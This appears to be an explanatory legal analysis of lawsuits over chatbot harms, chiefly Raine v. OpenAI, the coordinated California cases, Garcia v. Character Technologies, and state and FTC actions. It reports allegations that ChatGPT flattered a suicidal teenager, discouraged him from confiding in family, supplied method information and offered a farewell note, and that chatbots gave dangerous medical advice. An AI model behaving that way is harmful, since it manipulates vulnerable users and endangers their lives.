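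A court may accept evidence that a scientist would consider weak. For example, the difference between nine failures in 100 runs and three in 100 could be due to chance, but a jury could weigh it together with staff messages, expert testimony and the transcript, and find causation more likely than not.

The plaintiff must also show that the reply contributed to the harm. If there is a 67% chance that the design caused the reply and an independent 60% chance that the reply caused the harm, the chance of both is about 40%. Juries do not normally multiply probabilities this way, but a plaintiff with strong evidence about the training can still lose if the evidence that the reply harmed the user is weak.

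A jury doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot's applause came from SFT examples or from the reward, because the same developer chose both as parts of one design. In that respect the legal question is easier than the scientific one, since a scientist may want to separate the two sources, which can be hard.

### Why "emergent" is not a defence on its own

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the argument that nobody can trace a chatbot's output to a particular piece of programming. This argument helps a company more against some legal claims than others.

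| Claim | What matters about the developer's knowledge | Does it help that nobody planned the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | The developer need not have known of the defect | Not by itself |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Whether the danger was known or knowable | Yes, if nobody could have known |
| Negligence | Whether a careful company would have foreseen the harm | Yes, if the harm was unforeseeable |
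| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud, including conscious disregard of safety | Often, unless the company learned of the danger and ignored it |

If OpenAI's account of the reward is right, its goblins would count as a design effect under the first row, even though no one at the company wanted them. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

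These rules help plaintiffs only if a chatbot is a product. Strict liability traditionally covers goods, such as cars and drugs, and companies can argue that a chatbot is a service or that its replies are protected speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI: the family's case

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their *Complaint* (2025) on 26 August, making seven claims against OpenAI and Altman. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and what Adam suffered. The Raines want damages and an order requiring safeguards.

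The parents' account remains an allegation. They say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by late autumn. They allege that it presented itself as the one who truly understood him, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a farewell note.

They blame GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy, constant availability and habit of prolonging conversations. Besides the transcripts, Edelson PC cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was explaining an update it began to release on 24 April, 13 days after Adam died. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates is more relevant, since Adam's last two weeks fell after the late March update.

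In October 2025 the family amended the complaint, keeping the same seven claims but now alleging intentional misconduct. The parents said OpenAI had deliberately dismantled its self-harm safeguards to increase engagement. That could support punitive damages, for which California requires clear and convincing evidence. The published rules only partly fit this account. The lawyers also claim that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but they make this claim on "information and belief", a phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

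The family also blames a rushed launch. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's release up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They say this cut months of planned evaluation to a week. Their evidence is press reports and statements by former and unnamed employees, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

If OpenAI did shorten its testing, that is evidence about whether it was careful. It is weaker evidence about what caused the harm, because the risks that could stop a launch in 2024 did not include emotional reliance or suicide. A longer review of cyberattacks and biological weapons might not have changed Adam's conversations. The original test plan would show whether OpenAI had planned to test long conversations about self-harm.

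#### The 377 flagged messages

According to the amended complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, but OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert his parents. If the system produced those scores at the time, the scores are evidence that the company had warning signs about Adam specifically, as well as about a general risk.

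The server logs should record when the system scored each message, what score would have triggered an action and whether anyone saw the result. An automatic score that nobody read does not prove that an employee knew Adam was in danger. It may still support the design claim, since the parents argue that the system should have acted without waiting for an employee.

The family's lawyers also say that the system gave a risk score of 0% to an image Adam sent on his last night. If so, the detector could fail when a user was in immediate danger, which weakens the suggestion that OpenAI had a reliable safety tool and left it off.

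Other counts are harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The chatbot's total would include any references to suicide hotlines, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT encouraged him. The complaint also puts his use at over 300 messages a day in one passage and over 650 in another. The full logs could resolve this difference.

#### Test scores and a safer alternative

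In OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-prompt test of requests for self-harm instructions and 73.5% on a test with longer conversations. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI had tested the model in a way that hid its main danger. The figures show that a better test was possible and that a perfect score on the single-prompt test was poor evidence of safety. But OpenAI published both results four months after Adam's death, so they do not establish when it first learned of the weakness. If the test with longer conversations also used harder prompts, length would explain only part of the difference.

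The family argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by having it stop conversations about self-harm, just as it refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's own description of its training at a hearing in a separate copyright case. The comparison shows that a firm refusal was technically possible, but not that ending the conversation would be safer for a suicidal person.

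The amended complaint contains a better proposal, made by a group of clinicians in September 2025. They recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying at once that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. OpenAI could test that design against the original on the same conversations, though this would measure the replies and not whether people sought help.

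### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its central argument, that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people around him in his last weeks. Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI* reports that the company also argued he had sought advice elsewhere, including on a suicide forum.

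Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently, but ChatGPT could still have been a substantial factor in his death, because a product can injure someone who was already vulnerable. No one can repeat his last months with another model, so the jury would have to rely on the timing of events, the transcripts and expert opinion.

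The referrals need the same scrutiny as the flags. A chatbot that recommended help 100 times could still have given dangerous replies at other times, or in the same message. Its responses when the danger was greatest matter most. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, OpenAI (2025) says that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

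OpenAI also argued that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to PC Gamer, citing the Guardian. OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, but that ban suggests the company foresaw such use. By May 2024, it had also published instructions for how its models should respond to suicidal users. The misuse defence would be stronger if Adam had to work hard to get around the safeguards, which an expert could check by rerunning his requests.

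The court has not ruled on any of this. In February 2026, a judge combined the case with other lawsuits despite the family's objection. Public reports up to early December 2026 included no trial date and no ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective.

### The coordinated California cases

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re*, dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 lawsuits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. The order paused all 12 lawsuits until a coordination judge took over and barred new discovery motions in the meantime. Coordination can spare plaintiffs separate disputes over the same records, but it also tied the Raines, who had sued first, to the other cases' timetable.

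The lawyers who asked for the lawsuits to be coordinated blamed the same five features as the Raine complaint, in almost the same words, so the repetition is not independent evidence about GPT-4o. The chat transcripts could provide independent evidence if people who had never met received similar replies under similar conditions, but they could not show how often those replies caused harm.

One of the 12 suits is about a killing in Connecticut, and it was the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the victim's estate, represented by First County Bank, alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". If Microsoft had a copy of the safety review, it could confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of the testing.

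At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three more in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The word count shows what they discussed, but we would need the sequence of messages to tell who introduced the idea and whether ChatGPT challenged it.

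Another October suit resembles the medication case. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the transcript contains such a schedule, the link between reply and harm is more direct than in the medication case, where the chatbot only praised a decision the man had already made.

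In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over two deaths because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The gunman's chat logs are the obvious evidence on whether OpenAI could have known his plans.

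OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment. In February 2026 it said that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances of these cases. That is true of complaints in general and of defendants' answers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important early ruling came in a case against Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company, the app's founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. She blamed the app's weak protection for children and its characters that imitated real people and intimate partners, and offered her son's conversations as evidence.

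In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also found that the companies had not shown at that stage that free-speech protections barred the suit (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). Google strongly disagreed with the decision, and Character.AI said it had measures to prevent conversations about self-harm.

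A judge ruling on a request to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or caused the death. No jury will decide that either, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. A settlement also keeps discovery records that were never filed in court out of public view.

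### State lawsuits and regulators' demands

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that the company promised safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful.

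The eight states blame sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, which they say OpenAI used to increase engagement and build dependency. They also object to weak age checks and guardrails that are easy to get around. Their evidence includes whistleblower warnings and examples of chatbot responses that gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight separate investigations.

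Deception requires different proof from a design defect. The states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its tests showed, and they may not have to prove that a reply caused a particular death. A win could therefore establish that OpenAI misled the public about safety without explaining why ChatGPT gave harmful responses.

The Florida Attorney General raised similar concerns in a suit under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and says the office investigated before suing. That law lets the state subpoena witnesses and documents during an investigation, so officials can obtain records before a private plaintiff would reach discovery.

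The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power and can use it without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, how they approve characters and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could reveal what each company measured, but they are largely confidential unless the FTC publishes a report. The agency began a comparable study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

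### Internal documents that have become public

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal debates, including the Slack discussion about sycophancy and the later memo on daily users, comes from reporters. Lawyers can use those reports to decide which messages to ask for, but a court would still want the messages themselves, with their dates and replies.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta standards that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Because Meta had permitted such conversations in writing, it could hardly call the behaviour emergent if a chatbot had one while the standards applied. But the document does not show whether Meta trained its models on those rules or how often the models followed them.

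In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In one, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused. Meta accused the state of picking out misleading extracts. If the message is accurate, it is direct evidence that the company considered an alternative and rejected it. A family suing over a particular child would still have to show that the parents would have used the controls.
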